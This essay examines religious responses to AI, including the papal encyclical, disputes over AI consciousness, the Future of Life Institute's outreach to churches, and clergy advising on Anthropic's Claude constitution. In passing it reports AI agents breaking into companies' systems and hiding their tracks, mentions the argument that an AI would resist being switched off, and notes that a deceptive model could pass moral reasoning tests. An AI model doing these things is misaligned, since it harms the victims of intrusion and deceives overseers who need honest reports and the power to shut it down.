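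The biblical model is the Tower of Babel, whose builders wanted a tower that reached the heavens so that they could make a name for themselves. The story raises no concern about whether the tower is structurally sound. In *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'*, The Tablet's extracts from the encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) describes humanity as choosing between a new Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. *AI*, Elizabeth Scalia's column for Catholic readers, compares AI developers to Adam and Eve, who believed the serpent's promise that they would be like God. Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, similarly charges that people in the industry want to "build God".

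Leo's position is less sweeping than the image of Babel suggests. In the *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he denies that technology is "inherently evil" but also calls it "never neutral", since it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. On that view, motive matters a great deal. Building a powerful AI to cure tuberculosis would be morally different from building the same AI to rule one's competitors, and only the second would obviously fit the image of Babel.

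Safety advocates sometimes talk about pride too, but they treat it as a practical fault. An overconfident engineer is dangerous because he skips tests. For Scalia, pride would be wrong even in an engineer who ran every test.

The disagreement wouldn't affect a vote on a pause this year, because both groups would have a reason to support it. It would matter if researchers showed convincingly that they could build superintelligence safely. Most safety advocates would then want to lift the pause, while people who oppose any attempt to build superintelligence would want to keep it. Some alliances work for decades before a disagreement like this matters, but this one might have to face it sooner.

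### Would a perfectly safe superintelligence be welcome?

Many effective altruists and rationalists hope for a superintelligence that cures diseases, ends poverty and leaves people free to do what they like. They want to delay it to get it right.

Christians have several reasons to be less enthusiastic. The evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement rejected a life of pure leisure, and the Vatican thinks work is part of a good life. People might also start to treat a machine that always knew best as a god. A husband who always got excellent advice from it on how to comfort his wife might in time stop trying to understand her himself. Making AI safe wouldn't remove any of these problems, and perfect reliability would make some of them worse.

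But Christianity has room for a superior mind that serves people. An unsigned column published by the Greek broadcaster Skai proposes that, "instead of raising a demigod", engineers try to build an angel like Gabriel, a being with more intelligence and power than humans whose purpose is to serve them. The suggestion is partly playful, but Thomas Aquinas did think that angels have greater intellects than humans, and he didn't think this lowered human dignity. So higher intelligence can't be what offends in itself, though a Christian could answer that God made the angels, whereas a company would make the AI.

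Campaigners have found wording that people can support whether or not they think superintelligence should ever be built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. A safety advocate can sign because of the requirement for scientific agreement, while a pastor who would never want superintelligence can sign because of the requirement for public support, and then try to keep the public from ever giving it.

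### Can an AI have moral status?

A being has moral status if people owe it something for its own sake. Unlike a toaster, a dog has some moral status, which is why kicking it is wrong even if nobody owns it.

The pope writes in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, quoted in Letters from Leo's *NYT*, that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and have no moral conscience. In *Dignity vs. consciousness*, Sullivan (2026) gives a philosophical version of the Catholic view, in which human minds not only process information but also grasp truth, goodness and beauty, which are objective features of reality. Because the argument is about what a mind can grasp, an AI system that wrote flawless essays about beauty wouldn't refute it.

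Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the encyclical's presentation, is less sure. He leads research into what happens inside the company's models. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* recounts that he mentioned in his Vatican remarks that researchers were finding functional equivalents of human emotions in the models. A functional equivalent of fear would be an internal state that does some of what fear does, such as making the system avoid things, whether or not it feels anything. "We don't know if AI models are conscious," Olah told the New York Times in a story republished by The Indian Express as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). He believes that if they might suffer, the responsible thing is to avoid hurting them.

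His argument holds even if the probability that AI can suffer is small. If there were a 1% chance that a million running copies of a model could suffer, cheap precautions might be worth taking, just as people buy insurance against fires they don't expect. Scalia believes that AI can never have a conscience or the kind of consciousness that judges right and wrong. The argument gives no reason for precautions to someone who also puts the chance of AI suffering at zero.

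People on each side disagree among themselves. In the same New York Times story, a Microsoft executive warns that training models as if they were conscious is dangerous. Father Brendan McGuire, a former technology executive who now leads a parish in Silicon Valley, agrees that AI has no soul. Yet he helped Anthropic with the written principles that guide its Claude models, and he describes the way such systems learn from correction as "the genuine formation of a conscience".

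This dispute over consciousness seldom blocks work on safety, because a system can escape control whether or not it feels anything. Letters from Leo relays a report that Olah considered withdrawing from the Vatican event over what the encyclical said about consciousness, but he still went. The dispute would, however, block a law giving AI systems their own protections, which most churches would presumably oppose.

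The possibility that an AI could be conscious also creates a problem within AI safety. Scalia mentions a rabbi who remarked that a conscious AI would be enslaved. If he is right, precautions of the kind safety advocates recommend, such as locking a system in a secure computer, testing it for months and deleting it when it misbehaves, could be ways of mistreating someone. A Catholic who accepts the pope's view of AI can recommend them without that worry.

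### Human enhancement

Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Posthumanism, in the sense that worries the Vatican, is the hope for successors who are no longer human in any ordinary way. Leo explicitly rejects both, as The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) reported.

Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the Church's humanism, based on the dignity of limited creatures, with a "Promethean" humanism in Silicon Valley that values striving past every limit. Its example of the second is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes AI will speed up medicine until lifespans reach "escape velocity". He means that treatments would add years of life faster than people use them up, so most people now alive could live as long as they wanted. He concedes that biology may not allow it.

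Leo objects to using technology to seek a transcendence that only faith can offer. The Church isn't against medicine, and a Catholic can welcome a drug that gives a woman of 80 another ten healthy years. It is harder to say where such treatment becomes the rejection of limits that Leo warns about, since each new drug would look much like the last.

Some religious thinkers are more open to the idea of humanity changing. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian who spoke at the same webinar as Herzfeld, sees technology as an extension of biological life and doesn't regard present-day humans as the end of evolution. Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen, writing for AI and Faith, describe religion and transhumanism as "not simply in conflict" because each keeps reinterpreting the other. The investor Peter Thiel, a self-described Christian, warns about the dangers of slowing technology. According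 to an article from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, he speculated in a Cambridge lecture about who the antichrist might be and worried about the pope allying himself with a "woke" American president.

Delio is open to enhancement but also thinks that technological change needs to slow down, which suggests that people's views on enhancement don't determine their views on AI policy. A transhumanist and a bishop can both support a bill on testing AI models because it needn't mention ageing, even though they wouldn't agree on what the tests are meant to protect.

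### Future generations and present harms

Catholic teaching, like longtermism, recognises duties to later generations. In his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis called solidarity between generations a basic question of justice. The two differ mainly over how to weigh the number of people who might ever live. A longtermist may multiply a small reduction in risk by an enormous number of possible future people and conclude that reducing the risk outweighs nearly everything else. Most Christians don't believe they are responsible for how many people ever exist, and many expect God to end history before most of those people could be born.

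Even if only the roughly 8 billion people alive now count, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. At about 600,000 deaths a year, malaria would take more than 130 years to kill that many.

The one percentage point is the weak part of this calculation. Health workers can count malaria deaths and measure how many a net prevents, but nobody can measure how much a grant to an AI laboratory reduces the chance of extinction, and the reduction could be zero. A priest who runs a food bank may also think he owes the particular people in front of him something he doesn't owe to people he only might help.

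Herzfeld's concerns are typical of religious discussions of AI. Along with war, she discussed inequality, discrimination and the electricity that data centres use. Researchers in the "AI ethics" camp would recognise nearly all of these concerns.

Donors have to choose between bednets and alignment research, but legislators can protect workers in one bill and require tests for dangerous models in another. Their time is still limited, and if negotiations go badly they may give up one measure to save the other. A coalition should probably decide in advance which parts of a bill it would refuse to trade away.

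### Is AI safety an apocalyptic religion?

Critics often describe AI safety as a religion whose members don't recognize it as one. The parallels are easy to find. In the AI safety account, a being of almost godlike intelligence will arrive soon and either destroy humanity or bring abundance and perhaps an end to death, and a small group understood this before everyone else. That group has founding texts and gatherings, and some members have rearranged their lives around the prediction. The Skai column says that many AI engineers don't pay into their pensions because they expect either unprecedented prosperity or extinction before they retire. It also says that the idea of a creation that turns on its creator has obvious religious overtones, though the people who fear it angrily deny holding any eschatology, or doctrine about the end of the world.

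Some versions of the charge are aimed at people outside AI safety. Coda Story, a news outlet, accuses technology leaders of creating something like a new religion with "prophets, disciples, and promised salvation". That description fits an executive who promises to cure all disease better than it fits a campaigner who wants to stop him. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, Woodward (2026) introduces a podcast about the theological language used by both accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect catastrophe.

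The standard reply is that a claim's resemblance to prophecy has no bearing on whether it is true. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors found a world government. A sceptic could have dismissed this story of ruin, judgement and redemption as a secular Book of Revelation. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, figured out the following year how a nuclear chain reaction might work, and lived to see the bombing of Hiroshima. Wells was wrong about the world government, but he was right about the bombs, and people could find that out only by studying atoms.

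This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. People have predicted the end of the world many times, often sincerely, so the idea seems to attract people for reasons unrelated to evidence. If that attraction helps a belief spread, the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence that it's true. The Skai column cites a 2023 survey of almost 2,800 AI researchers, about half of whom thought a catastrophe for humanity was possible. Calling a catastrophe possible is a weak claim, and a sceptic could reasonably wonder how many of the researchers were influenced by the mood in their profession. The sceptic still has to address the arguments themselves, such as the one about a machine that can't reach its goal once somebody has switched it off.

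A more useful comparison is how believers respond when they are wrong. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. Anyone who forecasts an AI disaster by a certain year, and is just as confident after the year passes without one, can fairly be compared to them. Safety researchers can at least point to observable events, such as the AI agents that broke into other companies' computer systems in 2026 and covered their tracks. That doesn't prove that extinction is likely, but this kind of evidence could have counted against the researchers' concerns.

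The Skai author thinks laboratories should embrace the resemblance, and suggests training models on something like the doctrine of original sin so that they keep doubting their own apparently good intentions. As evidence, the author cites Tim Hwang of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, who found that giving a model religious texts improved its results on tests of moral reasoning. But the author also notes that professional ethicists behave no better than other academics. This suggests that reasoning well about morality is different from acting well, and that a deceptive model could get top marks on a moral reasoning test.

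The charge that AI safety is a rival faith could still get in the way of an alliance, since a Christian who believes it may not want AI safety leaflets in her church. But pastors who preach on Revelation are used to the idea that the world could end and may find it less embarrassing than a senator would.

### Does the industry share the Catholic view of the person?

Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, thinks observers exaggerate the distance between the Church and the people who build AI. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (Camosy, 2026), he accepts that transhumanism has some influence in Silicon Valley but argues that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's "pro-human vision".

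He has some first-hand evidence. On 6 June 2026 he attended an event about the encyclical at Our Lady of Peace, a large Silicon Valley parish. In his RNS column *Pope Leo, come to Silicon Valley* (2026), he wrote that well over 300 people came at nine on a Saturday morning, and that he met staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Several religious employees told him they were deeply apprehensive about what was happening inside their companies, and some secular ones were grateful that the pope had stepped in.

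People who attend an early Saturday event about an encyclical are not typical of the AI industry, though. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google AI researcher who co-founded a San Francisco group house called AGI House, gave The Spokesman-Review nearly the opposite account. He said of the Church and the technologists that "they are not in dialogue", and doubted that the encyclical would affect Silicon Valley at all. But his housemates chose to live in a house named after artificial general intelligence, so his sample is no more representative than Camosy's. We would learn much more from an anonymous survey of laboratory staff than from either man.

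Camosy's phrase also covers a range of beliefs. A secular engineer can care deeply about human beings, and want them to stay in charge, without believing that God made them or that a newborn and a physicist have equal worth for the same reason. She shares the Church's conclusion about AI but little of its doctrine of the person. She would be Camosy's ally in refusing to build a reckless product, but she may disagree with him about euthanasia.

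### Do ordinary believers share these worries?

Polls suggest that many churchgoers are uneasy about AI, but it is unclear whether they share their leaders' concerns. Most evangelicals in the Infinity Concepts survey thought AI dangerous, but some may have been thinking of a machine that escapes human control, and others of a grandson's chatbot or their own jobs. Lifeway asked churchgoers about a different concern, AI's influence on Christianity.

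Barna found that church members were far more comfortable than their pastors with religious uses of AI, such as spiritual counselling. That gap is a reason not to assume that members agree with their denomination's official statement, or that the world's 1.4 billion Catholics share a pope's view of machine consciousness.

A pollster could find out how far believers share the safety advocates' main fear by asking a random sample whether companies should stop building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and whether companies should build it once they can show this. Believers who said yes to the first question and no to the second would object to building such AI at all. A safety campaign would want to know how many believers hold this view before it promised anyone a safe superintelligence.

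## What outreach have AI safety groups tried?

AI safety groups have collected signatures from religious leaders, held workshops with them, and paid for lessons on AI in churches and mosques. Nearly all of this has happened since 2024, and the Future of Life Institute organised or funded most of it. The signers include prominent evangelicals and a papal adviser. Much less is known about the lessons, because their organisers have reported how long they should last but not what anyone learned from them. Critics accuse the institute of paying churches to carry its message, but the institute says it is helping believers put forward their own views.

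### The faith leaders' letter of 2023

An early attempt to involve religious leaders in the politics of AI safety came from outside the safety movement. In autumn 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, about 30 faith and belief leaders met to discuss AI. Google hosted the meeting and Sajid Javid, a former home secretary, chaired it. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life supported it. Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence* reported that the participants then sent an open letter to the science minister, Michelle Donelan.

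The signers admitted they might not be experts on AI. They argued that religious groups are often the first to notice when something harms their own community, and that they could act as watchdogs over developers and policymakers. They asked for ethical guidelines, accountability and better public education about AI. They also wrote that AI raised "arguably existential questions", which a safety researcher would probably take to mean human extinction, though a theologian might mean the purpose of life.

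The group planned to launch a British commission on AI, faith and civil society that December. The signers mainly wanted a place in the discussion rather than a particular rule, so it is hard to say how far the letter succeeded.

### The Future of Life Institute's religious programme

The Future of Life Institute began publishing essays by religious authors in May 2024, as part of a programme led by Will Jones. The institute explains its reasoning in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, saying that about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, while those with power over AI tend either to reject the idea of God or to talk about building one. It concludes that people with very unrepresentative beliefs are making decisions for everyone else.

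The first essay was Hindu. Catholic, Jewish and Islamic essays followed later in 2024, and a Buddhist one in January 2025. The essays expressed quite different hopes for AI. The Hindu essay called for AI that improves human welfare and helps people evolve spiritually, while the Islamic essay called for people and communities to keep the option of refusing AI in their devices, services and institutions. The Catholic essay called for AI that respects freedom of speech and religion but also objective moral truths. Someone could share all of these hopes without worrying that AI might escape human control.

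The institute has also hosted or joined a series of meetings:

| Date | Place | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cambridge | Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers | Discussed AI's effects on religious life |
| July 2024 | Museum of the Bible, Washington | Christian and Jewish computer scientists, academics and Bible translators | Discussed what American churches could contribute |
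| October 2024 | Vatican City | Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Jones | Tegmark urged the Church to oppose AGI but accept useful AI tools |
| November 2024 | Abuja | Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders | Issued a joint communiqué |
| May 2025 | Catholic University of America, Washington | Tegmark, Johnnie Moore and a Microsoft adviser | Held a panel on religious liberty at the conference where Moore launched his letter to Trump |
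| July 2025 | Nairobi | 25 African bishops and archbishops | Discussed what the race to AGI could do to African societies |
| September 2025 | Vatican City | Tegmark and other AI researchers | Appealed to Pope Leo for limits on AI |
| September 2025 | Haridwar, India | Politicians, academics, spiritual thinkers and AI experts | Discussed AI and Indian religious traditions |
| November 2025 | Salt Lake City | Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and leaders | Discussed AI risks in the light of their theology |

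The Museum of the Bible workshop was a side event at a meeting of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in science. The institute ran it with AI and Faith, a network of people who work on technology and religion. Attendees presumably cared about both subjects already, so the workshop was better suited to finding allies than to changing minds. AI and Faith later wrote lessons for congregations with funding from the institute.

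The leaders at the Abuja meeting had far larger followings. They came from the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella body for Nigerian Muslims. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, most of them Christian or Muslim, and the two groups have often been in conflict, so a joint statement on any subject is an achievement. The leaders agreed that religious leaders should help steer Nigeria's use of AI through education and governance, and two national newspapers covered their communiqué. It isn't known whether pastors and imams who weren't at the meeting acted on it.

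The Vatican workshop of September 2025 came closest to the safety campaigners' goals. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, assembled a group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The group appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a ban on developing superintelligence. But this was a request to the pope, so it doesn't show that the Church agreed.

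### The faith liaison and the Washington gathering

The institute also employs a theologian, Brian Boyd, as its US faith liaison. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Brian J. A. Boyd*, he has degrees in philosophy and theology from Notre Dame and Oxford, and belongs to a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank on the American right. In an interview published by Catholic Times, he said that as a student of moral theology he was drawn to writers who worked for a "world in which it is easier to be good". He can speak to a bishop as a fellow Catholic, which few AI safety campaigners can. He has also criticised AI companies, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was "some aspect of PR" in their approaches to clergy.

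In June 2026, a month after the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* came out, the institute's religion team held a small two-day gathering in Washington. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes the attendees as a mix of computer scientists, leaders from several faiths, policy specialists and experts on subjects such as policing and neuroscience. On the first day they discussed how clergy use AI, and heard that pastors also get lonely and may be tempted by AI companionship. They spent the second day on the encyclical, including what people of other faiths might borrow from it or dispute.

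The participants found common ground in "digital sobriety", the encyclical's advice to use restraint with technology that competes for people's attention. It reminded Khan of Islamic practices of intention and restraint, and Vish of the Christian idea of guarding one's mind. They also saw a weakness in the advice, because it treats AI as a matter of personal choice when some problems need national or global policy. Someone who gives up chatbots will probably benefit, but that won't prevent a company from training a dangerous model.

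Vish and Khan wrote nothing about superintelligence, although an organisation that wants to ban it organised the gathering. Either the subject hardly came up, or the problems of lonely pastors made a stronger impression on them.

### Grants to religious groups

The Future of Life Institute gives grants partly for political reasons. In 2025 it offered up to $5 million for projects to involve unions, parents, religious groups and others in AI safety. It explained in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* that many lawmakers understand the risks but don't feel enough pressure to act. One of these grants paid for AI and Faith's lessons. Another went to a Buddhist group that wanted to work out where Buddhists might help with AI safety.

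The Future of Life Institute later ran a grant programme open only to religious projects. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in total. Applications closed in February 2026, and the institute chose 16 projects. If it kept to the budget, the average grant was at most about $94,000.

Eleven of the 16 projects are Christian, counting one by Latter-day Saints. Two are Muslim, one is Hindu, one is Reform Jewish, and one works with both Christians and Muslims in Africa. The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will cover AI in a podcast, at a women's conference and in training for ministers. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington for Catholics who oppose "inhuman powerful AI". A network of around 350 churches in more than 120 countries, which seems to be the World Council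 of Churches, will draw up red lines for AI. A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will teach pastors about the psychological and spiritual dangers of AI companions.

All applicants had to identify "red lines", meaning moral limits that nobody should cross. The institute let them choose the limits, but gave as examples the 2025 letter to Trump and the appeal to Pope Leo, both of which oppose superhuman AI that people can't control. Grantees may not spend the money on lobbying, as US law defines it, or on supporting candidates. They can still hold conferences and issue declarations, which legislators might pay attention to.

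Outreach to the Latter-day Saints grew from a single contact. The Future of Life Institute supported Organized Intelligence, a Utah initiative that held the Salt Lake City meeting in November 2025. The institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for the initiative, and one of the 16 new projects will fund its conference, a "Magna Carta of AI" and a council of several faiths in Utah.

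### A course for churches and mosques

The most thorough attempt to reach ordinary believers is a course called Religious Voices and Responsible AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security, runs it with AI and Faith. They announced the project in IST's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). They chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle because those regions have large religious communities and a large technology industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* records a grant of $242,981 to IST, presumably for this project.

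Specialists in each religion worked on the materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists Kutter Callaway of Fuller Theological Seminary and Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham. The institute's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) introduces the steering committee, which was made up mostly of academics, theologians and technologists. One member, Riki Parikh, came from the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety advocacy group.

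By early November 2026 both versions of the course, each with five units, were free online. The Christian version has a study guide, a moderator's guide, and videos that approach ethical questions through Scripture. The Muslim version has a handbook, a discussion leader's guide, and slides. In the last unit, participants decide how to apply what they have learned, and the organisers expect members of the same group to decide differently. This is some evidence that the course isn't just recruitment, since a campaign would more naturally end by asking everyone to sign the same petition.

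The organisers tried out the course with eight local partners. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* names seven of them, four Christian and three Muslim. The main lesson the organisers report from the pilots is to allow one to two hours per unit for Christian groups and at least an hour and a half for Muslim ones, so the whole course takes between five and ten hours. They don't appear to have published how many people attended, whether anyone's opinions changed, or whether anyone contacted a legislator afterwards.

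The pilots also took place in communities close to the organizers. Three of the four Christian partners are in Pasadena, where Callaway's seminary is, and a member of the steering committee comes from the IMAN Center, one of the Muslim partners. A rural church in Alabama might react very differently.

The organisers could measure the course's effect inexpensively. If 20 churches asked for the course, they could choose ten at random to take it immediately and ask the others to wait six months. Before the second group began, they could ask members of all 20 churches the same questions about AI. Any large difference between the groups' answers would probably be due to the course.

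### Signatures

The Future of Life Institute has collected signatures from religious figures, which takes much less work than giving lessons. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, was signed by several whom American conservatives or Catholics would recognize. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti among the notable signers. Benanti is also the papal advisor mentioned in the headline of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

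Moore was firmer than in the letter to Trump five months earlier. He now called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". A president who wanted to race to superintelligence could no longer easily claim his support.

Kim was milder. He objected to a race for superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and to rushing into machines that people can't control. These objections don't rule out building superintelligence slowly and carefully.

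These signatures don't commit anyone else to a ban, including the denominations in Kim's association or, in Benanti's case, the pope. Campaigners can still use them to show a nervous Republican legislator that respected evangelicals support a ban, though not that ordinary churchgoers do.

Later declarations have been broader. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a "pro-human" set of principles with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The principles include keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable, and the signatories included unions and a conservative think tank. In April the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper noted that these new allies don't necessarily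 share the safety movement's most extreme fears. A pastor could endorse every principle because he worries about teenagers and chatbots, so his endorsement wouldn't show that he supports a ban on superintelligence.

### Other safety groups

Few other safety organisations seem to have worked with religious groups for long, though some individuals have moved between the two. Chris Scammell was chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and later co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative. He called the rapid acceleration of AI "a spiritual matter" in *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series*, an EIN Presswire announcement of a webinar with him and Will Jones. He thinks Buddhism can contribute something particular to thinking about AI because the technology shapes human attention and intention.

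Effective altruists have helped indirectly by advertising the religious grants in *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects* on the job and funding board of the movement's website. The board filed the grants under causes including "Building effective altruism". The category may just have been chosen loosely, but it might surprise applicants such as a pastor seeking money to teach his congregation about chatbots.

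### Who sets the agenda?

When religious leaders have more say over the agenda, they often choose different subjects. The American Security Foundation, which isn't an AI safety group, sponsored the summit of Christian and Jewish leaders in Athens in May 2026. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026) reported that Gerrit Gong spoke first. Gong is a member of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the highest governing bodies of the Latter-day Saints. He introduced research from four universities that found systematic religious bias in AI systems. He wanted people from many traditions to keep testing the models, and he wanted AI to become "as morally good as we make it powerful".

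Gong had also spoken at the Salt Lake City meeting that the Future of Life Institute supported, so he is a partner in both efforts. Safety campaigners want independent experts to test AI models and publish the results. Few of them would have started by measuring how chatbots describe religion, but a church that has paid attention to tests for bias may be quicker to understand why tests for dangerous abilities matter.

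Religious partners have had some influence within the institute's programme. For example, the Wheaton project is about AI companions, and an Orthodox project will study AI's effects on children and the family. But the institute decides which proposals to fund, and it is unclear whether religious partners have ever persuaded it to change its position on AI.

### Are churches carrying someone else's message?

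The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, an article in a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, accuses groups linked to effective altruism of paying religious communities to promote their agenda. Its author thinks these groups have no real sympathy with believers, want to "launder their agenda through the pulpit", and change the theology to suit each audience while promoting the same policy. The article points out that the institute distributed the letter to Trump, sponsored the conference where Tegmark and Moore appeared together, and has funded Christians, Muslims and Buddhists with quite different beliefs.

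Some of this is accurate. The institute said openly that it wanted more pressure on lawmakers and hoped that religious groups, among others, would supply it. It required red lines, gave examples it agreed with, and referred applicants to its own position on AI. A seminary that needed $100,000 could easily guess what kind of proposal the institute would favor.

Other parts of the accusation are weak. The author calls the campaign's agenda unpopular but cites no poll. In a national poll that the institute published with its superintelligence statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, though the institute is an interested party. The article also quotes Gong's remark that "we still need effective altruism" as praise for the movement, but he was contrasting it with the motives of profit-driven companies and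 may have meant only altruism that works.

The institute doesn't seem to have answered the newsletter directly, but it writes in its published terms that it is "obviously up to each group" to decide on its red lines, and it describes the aim as helping believers develop positions based on their own doctrine. The people involved make this more credible. Boyd is a Catholic theologian, Vish belongs to a church and Khan to a Muslim community, so it would be odd to describe them as outsiders using religion.

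The money probably affects which believers get heard more than it affects what they believe. New Polity probably didn't need a grant to dislike powerful AI, but with one it can hold an event in the capital. A Christian group that wanted faster AI development would have had little chance of a grant from this programme. Campaigns on every side choose allies this way, and it misleads people mainly when they don't know who paid. The organisers of the course for churches and mosques name their funder on its website, and TIME reported that the institute had circulated the letter to Trump.

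A better test will come when the 16 projects publish their conclusions. If the institute dislikes what Hindu scholars in India or Islamic scholars in the Middle East conclude, but still publicises their work and renews their grant, the accusation will look much weaker.

### Dependence on one funder

AI safety groups other than the Future of Life Institute have done very little religious outreach. The institute's religious grants with known amounts or upper limits total less than $2 million, and some of them may overlap. That total excludes staff, events and the Buddhist project, but it is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety.

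Christian education about AI also has sponsors outside the AI safety groups. The Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, at the University of Notre Dame, gives grants to organisations that want to adapt its Christian framework for thinking about AI, which is based on values including dignity, embodiment and love. The institute's projects would presumably continue without AI safety groups. But a sponsor like this has no particular reason to teach people about loss of control, the subject safety advocates most want churches to understand.

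The Future of Life Institute pays only the first year of a longer grant at the start and decides later whether to pay the rest, so its grantees can't count on long-term support. If the institute turned to other priorities, churches could keep using the free course, but somebody would have to find the money to update it, because lessons about AI written in 2026 will go out of date quickly.

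## Why are AI companies consulting religious leaders?

AI companies consult religious leaders mostly for advice on how their models should behave, such as what a chatbot should tell someone in despair. AI safety groups also seek out clergy, but they want them to press for limits on AI. Anthropic has been the most open of the companies about seeking this advice. Two Catholic clergymen commented on the document that guides its Claude models, and one of its co-founders spoke at the launch of the pope's encyclical. The companies probably want a good reputation as well as good advice, and it's hard to tell how much the advice has changed any model.

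### The Faith-AI Covenant

On 30 April 2026, people from Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies met religious leaders in New York for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group founded in 2018, organised the meeting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the group had previously worked with religious leaders on issues such as extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Its main partner in the project is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics.

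Hindus, Sikhs, Baha'is, Greek Orthodox Christians, Latter-day Saints, Catholics and Jews took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer named no evangelical body among the participants, though its list wasn't complete.

Shields hopes the meetings will eventually produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by, though these would have no legal force. The organisers planned more roundtables, with Nairobi and a city in China among the places mentioned, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi. It is unclear whether any of these has taken place.

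### Who advised on Claude's constitution?

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the model's intended values and behaviour. The company published it on 21 January 2026, after a user had got one of the models to reproduce much of the text. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noticed two Catholic clergymen among the outside reviewers. They were Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, and Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture department who helped write *Antiqua et Nova*.

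Anthropic now thanks 17 outside commenters by name. Besides the two clergymen, they include Brian Patrick Green, the Catholic technology ethicist at Santa Clara University; Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism; and the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. So Catholics and effective altruists commented on the same document, though they may not have discussed it with each other.

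Anthropic doesn't say what any of these people changed in the constitution, which its own staff wrote. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that "a host of religious and ethics leaders" had helped, which makes the share of religious leaders sound larger than the list suggests.

Green told the National Catholic Reporter (2026) that the constitution uses virtue ethics, which focuses on good character more than on rules or results. The idea is to train a model to see itself as a good decision-maker, in the hope that it will then make good decisions. Catholics have thought this way about people since at least Thomas Aquinas. Virtue ethics is a less obvious choice for a company with roots in effective altruism, because most effective altruists are consequentialists.

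Anthropic could easily have arrived at virtue ethics without help from Catholics. The tradition goes back to Aristotle, and Askell and a colleague started the Claude character project in 2023.

### The meeting in San Francisco

In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christians to its headquarters for two days of discussions and a private dinner with senior researchers. Business Report (2026), which republished the Washington Post's story, described them as Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business.

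One of them, Greg Cootsona, is a Presbyterian minister who runs AI and Faith, the network that used money from the Future of Life Institute to write lessons for congregations. He described the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. The meeting's rules let him report what people said but not who said it.

The group talked about what Claude should tell a user who might harm herself. The visitors heard that in a separate discussion, a Catholic had suggested reminding her that she is a child of God and that repentance offers a way back from failure. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment and that we have no soul. Somebody proposed training Claude to integrate both answers, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

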